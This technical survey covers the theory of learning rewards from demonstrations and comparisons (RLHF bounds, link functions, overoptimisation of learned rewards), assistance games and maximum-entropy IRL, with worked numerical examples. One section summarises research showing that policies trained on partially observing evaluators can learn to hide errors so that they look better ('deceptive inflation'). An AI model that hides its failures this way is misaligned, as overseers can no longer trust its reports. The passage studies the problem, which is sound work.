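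The other version assumes the learner follows the softmax rule with a known β, using its own estimates of Q, which approach the true values over time. The observer can then use the learner's mistakes to estimate how much worse the other actions are, by counting how often the learner has taken each action in each state and inverting the softmax formula. If the learner's total error in each state grows like the square root of the number of visits, the observer's total error over T steps grows as about |S|√T, ignoring logarithms and giving less weight to rarely visited states. The average error per step therefore falls as |S|/√T, so watching a million steps instead of 10,000 reduces it about tenfold.

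The constant in this bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so an action the learner takes once in 1,000 times can make the bound very loose. As with any softmax chooser, the observer recovers only differences in Q, not the reward itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the softmax rule is a doubtful model of limited ability, because the learner's estimates eventually become perfect even though its choices do not. They leave open what an observer could infer from someone whose estimates never become accurate.

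## Theory of acting on a reward learned from comparisons

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to say which of two attempts went better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program learns a reward from such judgements and then trains a policy on it. Unlike demonstrations, these judgements are about trajectories the learner produced, so what people can tell it depends on what it has tried.

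### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of the theory assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the softmax choice rule for two options. A person prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂ with probability

σ(β[R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Here R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, the sum of r(s, a) over its steps, and σ is the *link function*. As with choices between actions, a learner given σ and β can infer the difference in reward from how often people give each answer.

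People compare whole trajectories, but a planner needs a reward for each step. The usual method looks for step rewards whose sums make the recorded answers as likely as possible. Steps that both trajectories share cancel out, and a single answer can't show which of the other steps made the difference. Suppose people's answers imply that taking the short path to the corner café is worth 2 more than taking the long path to the station café. The difference could come from the path, the café or both. Comparing the short and long paths to the same café would settle it. But if the learner always takes the short path to one café and the long path to the other, more answers won't help.

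### Turning answers into rewards

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm may need millions of rewards, and nobody can answer millions of questions. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place an interface between the algorithm and the people. It works as follows:

1. The learner acts at random for one episode and keeps the resulting trajectory τ₀ as a reference. The interface starts with a given set of candidate rewards, which must include the true one.
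2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface computes R(τ) − R(τ₀) under every remaining candidate.
3. If the candidates agree to within a small tolerance, the interface returns one of these differences, and nobody has to answer a question.
4. If they disagree, people compare τ with τ₀ many times. The interface converts the frequency of their answers into a difference in reward and returns that.
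5. The interface then discards the candidates that fit the answers badly.

The same procedure works with single steps instead of trajectories. People judge only what the learner has actually done, because they might not know how to judge an artificial example.

The rewards the algorithm receives are slightly wrong, but none is off by more than the tolerance. When the states can be listed, standard algorithms still work if the tolerance is about ε/H, because the errors over an episode's H steps then add up to at most about ε. Wang and colleagues prove that these algorithms then need no more episodes than they would with the true rewards.

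The number of questions is on the order of

d²/(α²g²),

ignoring logarithms. Here g is the error in reward that the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible differences in reward. The number d, the *eluder dimension*, measures how often a new trajectory can reveal a disagreement between candidates that fit all the earlier answers. It is about the number of features if the reward is linear in known features, and about SA if every state and action can have any reward. The number of episodes doesn't appear in the formula, so an algorithm that wastes ten times as many episodes doesn't need more answers.

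The learner may still need many answers. For step comparisons with a list of states, Wang and colleagues give rates of H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) questions. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps, β = 1 and an error of 1 out of 10, the formulas give 400,000 episodes and about 400 million questions. If the reward depends on only ten known features, the number of questions falls to about 250,000. These are upper bounds without their constants, so a real learner might need far fewer, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

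Comparing long trajectories can be much worse than comparing single steps. For single steps whose rewards differ by at most 1, the slope of the link function is never below about 0.2, so the factor 1/α² is about 26. For trajectories whose totals can differ by 10, the slope can fall to 0.000045, which raises the factor to about 480 million. When one trajectory is far better, people almost always choose it, so their answers hardly show how much better it is. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis could avoid this exponential dependence on H.

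Wang and colleagues also adapt one algorithm for comparisons of trajectories. The number of questions it needs is proportional to d, compared with d³ when the same algorithm is used through the interface, but it also depends on how hard the transition model is to learn. In theory, having people rank K trajectories at once reduces the number of questions by up to a factor of about K. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because the theory relies on several judgements by one person in one sitting being independent.

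The interface makes queries only about places the algorithm visits, rather than learning the whole reward before training the policy. Wang and colleagues point out that without a good existing dataset, learning the whole reward first requires finding every trajectory that might matter, which is at least as hard as the original learning problem.

### When the link function is unknown

The reduction assumes that the learner knows the link function exactly. Wang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, even perfect data may not determine the best action. In their example, people prefer outcome A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different link function, which is piecewise linear, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

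Suppose the learner can have B for certain or take a gamble with a 61% chance of A and a 39% chance of C. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and 0.005 under the second, so B is better in one case and the gamble in the other. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would make B better in both cases.) The learner could collect any number of comparisons and still not know which option to choose.

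Wang and colleagues also require the link function to have a positive slope everywhere. This rules out people who never make mistakes, whose answers would reveal only a ranking.

People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no reward can explain. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a *von Neumann winner*, a policy, possibly randomised, whose trajectories people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. They find it by having two copies of a learner compete. If people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, and the states can be listed, this takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes and as many questions. But winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a high average reward. A policy that usually does a little better than the others but occasionally causes a disaster can still win most comparisons, because each disaster loses only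 one comparison, however bad it is.

### One signal per episode

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that receive only a noisy score for each whole episode. It proves that, when total rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner can find a policy within ε of optimal in about C·d·H³/ε² episodes. C measures how hard it is for a single fixed dataset to cover the states and actions that every policy in the class visits, and d measures how varied the candidate rewards and value functions are. This is only about H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs when it receives a reward at every step.

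For every h, their algorithm runs its current policy for the first h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. Episodes with different switch points help separate the contributions of individual steps. The same rate holds for comparisons, up to a factor that grows as exp(2β)/β², so the flat link function is still a problem.

It is also important that the algorithm chooses its reward and value function together. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step example in which fitting the reward before the value function fails permanently. The first step has the same reward whatever the learner does, and at the second step the learner chooses between actions a₁ and a₂.

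| | First step | a₁ at second step | a₂ at second step | Total with a₁ | Total with a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong reward | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner takes a₂, both rewards fit its data perfectly. If it selects the wrong one, under which a₂ is better, it will keep taking a₂ and never collect the one observation that would correct the mistake. An algorithm that is optimistic about the reward as well would try a₁, because one candidate reward predicts 0.40 for it.

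Chen and colleagues prove that a single score per episode can be nearly useless, using a two-step environment whose transitions are known. The first reward increases as the learner's action gets closer to a hidden direction, and the second decreases by the same amount, so the total is flat except for a small bump when the action is almost exactly right. With a reward at each step, the learner can tell whether it is getting closer and needs about d²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of dimensions. If it sees only the total, it has to find the bump by chance, and the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially in d.

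Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the cost for a learner that can't collect new data. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, it needs on the order of H⁴C*/ε² labelled trajectories, where C* measures how rare the best policy's states and actions are in the dataset. A matching lower bound shows that the factor H⁴ is unavoidable. For rewards at every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε². The lower bound for single labels holds even in an environment with two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the extra factor comes entirely from adding H rewards into one number. Comparisons give the same main rate, again up to constants that depend on the link function. (Chen and colleagues' H³ looks better only because they limit the total reward to 1. On Ren and Xie's scale it would be H⁵.)

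These results assume that the label reflects a sum of rewards over the steps. Ren and Xie prove that if the label records only whether every step succeeded, and the goal is also for every step to succeed, a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps. Suppose each of 20 steps has one right action out of two, and the data come from random choices. Each right action appears in half of the trajectories, but only about one trajectory in a million contains all 20, and all the others have the same label. Many real datasets record only success or failure, though a task would be much easier to learn if partial success were visible.

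### Smooth environments with one comparison per episode

In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) extend the theory beyond lists and linear features. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly according to a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state–action pairs are. In each round, the learner runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one answer about which trajectory was better.

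The algorithm estimates the reward from the answers and the consequences of actions from the observed transitions, using a separate regression for each. It then adds random noise to the estimated values so that it tries different trajectories. Its average loss per episode approaches zero, and it is the first algorithm with this guarantee when learning from comparisons in this setting.

The average loss can approach zero very slowly. If the rewards and transitions are only moderately smooth, with a decay parameter of 2 in the paper's notation, total regret over K episodes grows as K^0.917, so halving the average loss takes about 4,000 times as many episodes. With a parameter of 3 it takes 64 times as many, and for extremely smooth environments the factor approaches four.

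### Several imperfect sources

In practice, the answers often come from several people, or from automated evaluators, and each may be systematically wrong. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, compare each of M sources with an ideal judge. They add up the difference between the source's probability of preferring a trajectory and the ideal judge's, over all K episodes, and assume that the total is at most ω for every source. Their algorithm's regret is on the order of

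√(K/M) + ω,

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic and other constant factors. Regret here means the loss in the chance that the ideal judge prefers the learner's trajectory to that of a fixed reference policy.

With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 30, the formula gives 50 + 30 = 80, ignoring constants. With 25 sources it gives 20 + 30 = 50, because averaging reduces the random errors but not the bias. If the learner pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased, its regret can reach ω√K, or 3,000. The algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to episodes about which it is still uncertain, where a few biased answers could have a large effect.

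Biased answers also affect what the learner knows about the environment. If they make the short path look bad, the learner takes that path and sees the gate less often. Its estimate of how often the gate is closed therefore stays poor, even though it received no false information about the gate. Shi and colleagues therefore weight the transition data in a similar way, and focus on predicting the features of the next state that matter for planning.

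The assumption about ω is demanding because ω has to stay small compared with the number of episodes. If every source is off by five percentage points in every episode, ω is 500 after 10,000 episodes and 5,000 after 100,000. In the worst case, the average loss then never falls to zero. People's biases usually persist, so the theorem is most useful when the bias is small or when people become more accurate over time.

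*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) uses a Bayesian method that models the raters' varying competence and repeatedly draws a reward and a transition model that are plausible given the data. The thesis also proves bounds on the expected loss of the final policy.

### Which algorithms a computer can run

Many of these guarantees cover only how much data an algorithm needs, not how much computation. Pavlovic and colleagues note that several early algorithms for learning from comparisons search over all policies, and they credit Wu and Sun (2023) with the first efficient one for linear MDPs.

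| Algorithm | What people judge | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, interface with a list of states | Single steps | Efficient |
| Wang and colleagues, adapted algorithm | Whole trajectories | Joint search over policies, rewards and transition models |
| Chen and colleagues, general version | One score or comparison per episode | Nested optimisation, inefficient in general |
| Chen and colleagues, transitions without chance | One score per episode | A single, much simpler optimisation |
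| Shi and colleagues | M comparisons per episode | Efficient estimation in the linear case, then a search over policies |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | One comparison per episode | Time polynomial in the number of episodes |

### Low reward error, high regret

Wang and colleagues' guarantee requires every reward the algorithm uses to be nearly right, but developers usually fit a reward to a fixed set of comparisons and check its average error on similar data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy optimized for a reward with low average error can still have high regret.

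Suppose 99.9% of the trips in a dataset take the short path, which has a true reward of 8.6, and the learned reward matches this exactly. The other 0.1% cross a railway line. Their true reward is −8, but their learned reward is 12. The average error is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, which looks small. However, a policy that maximises the learned reward crosses the railway every time and gets a true reward of −8, so its regret is 16.6.

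The cause is a change in distribution. Railway trips hardly affect the average error because they are rare in the data, but optimisation makes them common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to covariate shift, the problem of using a statistical model on inputs unlike those it was fitted to. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it selects for the highest learned reward, and a reward can be high because it is greatly overestimated.

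Fluri and colleagues also prove that, for a given dataset that covers every possible trip, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. If every trip makes up at least a fraction p of the data, an average error of e means that no trip is off by more than e/p. The regret is then at most 2e/p, because the learned reward could be too low by e/p for the best trip and too high by e/p for the chosen one. In the railway example this limit is 40, which is too high to be useful. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the average error would have to be below 0.0005. In a large environment p is tiny, so the required error is unrealistically small. No level of average error is safe for all datasets, because the railway trips could always be rarer.

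A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from the behaviour in the data. The usual penalty makes the probability of each trip proportional to its frequency in the data times exp(R/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The policy then crosses the railway on about 3% of trips at λ = 1 and on 47% at λ = 0.5. Fluri and colleagues prove that such penalties don't remove the problem in general. A strong enough penalty would prevent the crossing, but it would also keep the policy from improving much on the data.

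Another precaution is to judge each option pessimistically, by a low estimate that is still consistent with the data, as Zhao and colleagues' algorithm for fixed datasets does. A pessimistic learner would avoid the railway because so few comparisons involve it. The data then have to cover a good policy well, but not all the bad ones. Ren and Xie rely on this for their guarantee, and *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses a similar condition for language models, where the data often contain many good responses and few poor ones. But a pessimistic learner also ignores unfamiliar options that are really better.

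Methods that fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without an explicit reward, have the same weakness. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that they can overfit chance answers about rarely sampled options. Suppose people prefer A to C 95% of the time, but the data contain only one comparison between them. There is a 5% chance that C won that comparison, and without restraint the best-fitting model would then rate C infinitely better than A.

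The learner can also update the reward as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward fitted to the starting policy's data is generally not the best fit for the data a later policy produces. The paper's method refits the reward after policy updates and gives each old comparison more weight if the new policy is more likely to produce it than the old one was. If railway trips go from 0.1% to 50% of the total, each old railway trip counts about 500 times as much. The method needs no new answers from people, but it can't help with trips missing from the data.

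### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

So far, the people comparing trajectories have known what happened in them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of a trajectory, such as the log of a software installation. They assume that an evaluator forms beliefs about what probably happened and compares trajectories by the softmax rule, using the total reward expected under those beliefs. If the learning algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it learns how good each trajectory looks to the evaluator, and the resulting policy maximises that instead of the true reward.

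Suppose a program can try to install a package, and the attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −5, a failure with the message hidden −6, and not trying 0. Trying is therefore worth 0.5 on average if the program leaves errors visible, and 0 if it hides them. But a hidden failure leaves an empty log, just as not trying does. An evaluator who sees an empty log and puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values the log at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, much more than leaving them visible. It looks better until the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

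Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy looks better than the best policy partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. In the opposite problem, *overjustification*, the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and an evaluator who doubts that a silent installation succeeded rewards the program for printing long logs they would prefer not to read.

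They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, optimising appearances leads to a worse policy, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. This is because how good a policy looks equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. If one policy looks better than another but is really worse, it must have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate.

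This result holds even with unlimited comparisons and a program that doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly which policy was running and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, but such an evaluator would have little need to look at the log.

A learning algorithm can do better if it knows the evaluator's beliefs and accounts for them. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons then determine the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant, in the example with long logs, but not in the example with hidden errors. There, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the program was set to hide errors, so the comparisons determine only an average over the two cases. A reward that strongly favors hiding errors still fits every answer. In four small tests, accounting for beliefs produced the best policy three times, though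 Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

When the comparisons determine the total rewards, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But someone still has to describe those beliefs, which differ between people, and nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them.

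## Theory of helping a person whose goal is unknown

The methods described so far collect evidence about what a person wants, then use it to plan. A household robot works alongside the person it serves, so it has to help while still learning what they want, and the person may act differently because the robot is watching.

### The assistance game

In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, define it as an MDP with two players. The next state is drawn from p(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's. The shared reward is r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ is the person's goal. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and sees all of the person's actions.

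In the game, the robot shares the person's reward rather than copying it. If the person likes coffee in the morning, the robot gets its reward when the person gets coffee. A robot that copied the person's reward would try to get coffee for itself.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies a version called a hidden-goal MDP. The person picks a goal from a list at the start of each episode and then follows a fixed policy for it. The policy needn't be good, but the robot has to know or estimate it.

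Fixing the person's policy turns the game into a planning problem for the robot alone. The person becomes part of the environment, and θ becomes a constant part of the state that the robot can't see. The result is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision maker sees only part of the state. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this equivalence to Shah and colleagues (2020).

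The robot needs to remember only its *belief* b(θ), the probability it currently gives each goal. When the person takes action a in state s, the robot applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each b(θ) by π(a | s, θ), the probability of that action under that goal, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to a person wanting coffee and 0.4 to tea. The right drink gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one −5, so making coffee at once has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. The robot could instead wait to see which cupboard the person opens, which reduces the reward by 1. Someone who wants coffee opens the left one 90% of the time, and someone who wants tea opens it 20% of the time. If the person opens the left cupboard, the probability of coffee rises to 0.54/0.62, or about 87%. Otherwise it falls to about 16%. Making the likelier drink then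 gives an average reward of 7.9, or 6.9 after subtracting 1 for waiting. If waiting reduced the reward by 4, the average would be only 3.9, and the robot should make coffee at once.

### What the game adds to learning a reward first

A method that learns a reward and then optimises it needs someone to decide when to stop learning. The robot in the example decides for itself by comparing what it would lose by gathering more evidence with how that evidence would affect the final drink. It can also do something useful under either goal while it watches, such as boiling the kettle, in which case it gets the full 7.9.

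*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Shah and colleagues, is the usual reference for comparing the two approaches. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), Shah and colleagues found that assistance satisfies people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats the special case in which the person reveals the whole reward at some later time. Until then, the best assistant balances expected reward against its ability to pursue whichever reward turns out to be true.

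Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on human ratings of single responses discourages an assistant from asking questions and can reward it for fooling the raters. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward is the person's true reward, so it gains nothing by looking better than it is.

But in the standard game the robot can't see that payoff, and has to estimate it from π(a | s, θ), its model of how the person acts. If the model is wrong, the robot can confidently pursue the wrong goal, just as a robot with a badly learned reward would. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that the robot needs an accurate model of the person. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats the person's biases as hidden, along with their goal. This is more realistic, but it brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty that different combinations of goals and biases can explain the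 same behaviour.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

A plan has to cover every belief the robot might come to hold. If the robot and the person each have five actions, there are 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of actions in ten steps, and each may leave the robot with a different belief.

Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether a robot can achieve a given expected reward in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. This holds even if the environment involves no chance, because the person's choices can be random. In the proof, the robot and the person take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the person's goal is to make one clause true. The person sets their variables at random, so the robot learns nothing about the goal until the end. Fern and colleagues call such cases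 pathological, since people's actions usually reveal something about their goals.

They get a much better result for a narrower class of problems, in which the robot offers help with one action at a time, such as opening doors for someone walking through a building. Useful help earns a reward of 1, useless help does no harm, and the person always accepts help that suits their goal. The robot rules out every goal that doesn't fit what the person has done, then offers the help most likely to suit the person's goal. Each time the person declines, the robot can rule out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. With a million equally likely goals, it can be wrong at most 19 times, however long the episode lasts.

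Finding an optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete in this class, so near-optimal help can be easy to compute even where optimal help is not. But we can learn little about consequences from this result, because an offer can affect the next state only by influencing which action the person chooses among those that already suit their goal. A declined offer means one missed reward but no lasting damage.

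### When the person can teach

The problem changes if the person also chooses a policy with the robot in mind. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert working alone would make two staples. But a robot that treats this as expert behaviour would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's, so a robot that assumes demonstrations are expert can give people a reason not to provide expert ones.

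Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies is also a POMDP, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |Θ| is the number of possible goals. In this POMDP, an imaginary coordinator tells the robot what to do and the person what to do under each possible goal. With five actions and ten goals, the coordinator has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible instructions for the person at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information, but the robot still has to plan over beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that nobody can program a person to follow a coordinated plan.

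### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the two players start without a coordinated plan and give the first provably efficient algorithms for learning one. Their game has T rounds:

1. The person sees their current preference θ, one of N possibilities, and takes one of M_H actions.
2. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and replies with one of M_A actions.
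3. Both receive the same reward between 0 and 1, which depends on θ and the two actions.

The preference can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. The standard of comparison is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one giving the person's action for each preference and the other giving the assistant's reply to each action. For a share α between 0 and 1, the *assistance regret* is

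α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players received).

The algorithms' regret grows more slowly than T for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the players will average at least about 0.57 in the long run.

Searching every pair of human and assistant strategies is impractical, since ten preferences, five human actions and ten possible replies give about a trillion pairs. But once the replies are fixed, the person's best action for each preference is easy to find, so only the replies need searching. Each additional action and reply also adds less value as the number already included grows. Known algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

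The players still have to coordinate. The person's algorithm plans for both players and carries out the person's half. The assistant learns by trial and error which reply works best after each human action, and must learn again whenever the plan changes, so the person's algorithm is designed to change plans rarely. Over T rounds, regret then grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the person can use it to tell the assistant each new plan, and the assistant doesn't have to relearn its replies. Regret then grows as T^(1/2), and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on T^(1/2) by more than logarithmic factors.

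With five human actions and ten replies, average regret under the worst-case formulas falls below 0.1 after about 90 quadrillion rounds without the code and about 60 billion with it. These figures leave out unknown constants.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than the 63% share. Suppose the person has k buttons, and the assistant can serve various trays of food, each of which suits some of the person's moods. The best plan assigns a tray to each button so that the k trays together suit as many moods as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share (about 63%) of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learner could solve this NP-hard problem if its regret against any larger share grew polynomially with the size of the game and no faster than T to some fixed power below 1.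 So no such learner exists unless RP = NP, which is very unlikely.

This proof works only if the person has more moods than buttons. With a separate button for every mood, the assistant could serve the best tray each time. People who can talk can send an enormous number of signals, so 63% is not a limit on how much an assistant can help in ordinary life.

A more important restriction is that the rounds have no state transitions, so serving the wrong tray has no effect on the next round. The assistant never has to learn a transition model, plan ahead or avoid mistakes it can't undo. The paper therefore settles much more about inferring what someone wants than about learning what actions lead to. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under one fixed preference as an open problem.

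### When one action settles the goal

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep the state transitions and look for games in which the person's first action reveals the goal. In their example, two blocks are stacked, and the person adds one block before the robot adds another. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

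Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 20% and assumes that the person acts as an expert working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape puts their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape may start with either block, so the robot expects them to choose the side half the time. If the person chooses the side, the probability of the wide shape rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person chooses the top, the robot is sure they want the tall shape and puts its block at the side. Either way they build the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit on the robot's belief an *inference ceiling*.

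Now suppose the person anticipates how such a robot will react. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to start with the top, because that makes the goal clear. Only someone who wants the wide shape still has a reason to start with the side. A robot that follows this reasoning can infer the goal from the first action.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works whenever every goal has its own informative actions and the person loses nothing by using them. In these *action-separable* games, one round of such reasoning gives optimal policies for the whole game, however long it lasts. The extra computation is proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions. However, the method requires the long-run value of every pair of actions under every goal, so someone must already have learned the transition model and solved the MDP for each goal.

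The class is also narrow. It requires at least as many human actions as goals, so a person with five actions can't single out one of ten goals in one step. The paperclip game doesn't qualify because teaching in that game means giving up some reward. Lazarski and Fisac leave open what happens when an action only narrows down the possible goals.

### What the person has to do

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm for the person keeps a weight for every pair of human and assistant actions, updates the weights using all past preferences, and converts them into a plan by a randomised procedure. Nobody does this in their head. A phone could do it for them, but it would need the person's preferences as input, and the assistant was supposed to learn those. Using the agreed code also interrupts what the person is doing. With five human actions, ten replies and a million rounds, announcing one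 new plan takes 26 actions chosen without regard to what the person currently wants.

The assistant sees the reward after every round. Most of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning does not rely on this information. A person could supply it by rating every reply, but the ratings would have to be accurate.

The assumption that preferences don't respond to the players also matters. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, in some games with five human actions any pair of algorithms would lose at least a third of a unit per round compared with the best fixed pair. People's preferences are not adversarial, but they respond to what an assistant has just done.

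Lazarski and Fisac make the more natural demand that the person think one step ahead about how the robot will interpret an action, but their guarantee assumes a perfectly rational person. In the block example, if someone follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and puts a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only from 20% to 31%, so the robot still builds the tall one. The belief reaches 71% at β = 5 and 95% at β = 10. These figures assume that the person imagines a robot that is itself fairly erratic, with β = 1. If they imagine a more reliable robot, with β = 10, someone who wants the tall shape has almost no reason to prefer the top, so the person would need a β of about 1,700 to raise the robot's belief to 95%.

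A robot that expects teaching can also do worse with someone who isn't teaching. If people act as experts working alone, half of those who want the tall shape will start at the side, and the robot will infer that they want the wide one. It then gets the goal wrong 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the robot that expects no teaching. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that others have raised similar doubts, but reply that their robot is more responsive to the person whether or not its model is accurate. This holds in the example because a person who learns how their robot reacts can get either shape, while the robot that expects no teaching never builds the wide one. Lazarski and Fisac's tests involve no human participants, so they don't show whether people would learn this quickly.

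Both papers also assume that people know what they want. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a researcher's retrospective on a 2019 paper about assistance, describes what happens without that assumption. If the person almost always suggests the best action, the robot can do well by taking the most frequent suggestion, so all of the difficulty in that setting comes from people who are still learning their own preferences.

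## Simulation experiments on recovering rewards from demonstrations

Algorithms for recovering rewards are hard to test on people, because nobody knows a person's true reward. In a simulation, a researcher can choose the reward, have a program act on it, and give the algorithm only the program's behaviour. The researcher can then compare the recovered reward with the true one, or train a new policy on the recovered reward and measure how much true reward that policy receives.

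### The maximum-entropy loop

Many of the algorithms in these tests build on *maximum-entropy IRL*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It describes the reward as a weighted sum of known features and looks for the weights under which the demonstrations are most likely. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical version:

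1. Count how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state.
2. Start with arbitrary weights.
3. Solve the MDP for the current reward, assuming softmax choices.
4. Compute how often the resulting policy would take each action in each state.
5. Lower the weights of features that this policy meets more often than the demonstrator does, raise the others, and return to step 3.

Suppose an observer of the café walker knows everything except c, the extra penalty for a closed gate. The gate is closed half the time, β is 1 and the true value of c is 4, so the walker takes the short path on 26.9% of trips and meets a closed gate on 13.4%. If the observer starts with c = 0, the model predicts a closed gate on 36.6% of trips. This is higher than the observed rate, so the algorithm raises c in proportion to the difference. With a step size of 10, c rises to 2.3, then 3.3, then 3.7, and eventually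 settles at 4.

The 2008 version has a flaw when outcomes depend on chance. It makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its total reward. At c = 4, it would predict that the walker takes the short path 58% of the time instead of 26.9%, because it gives so much weight to trips on which the gate happens to be open, as if the walker had some control over the gate. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010, and the corrected version gives the softmax rule.

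### The cost of the inner solution

Every change to the weights requires solving the MDP again. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' firefighting simulation has 1,200 states, seven actions and 50 steps, so one solution can take about 500 million multiplications. This is quick on a modern computer but would be slow in a much larger environment.

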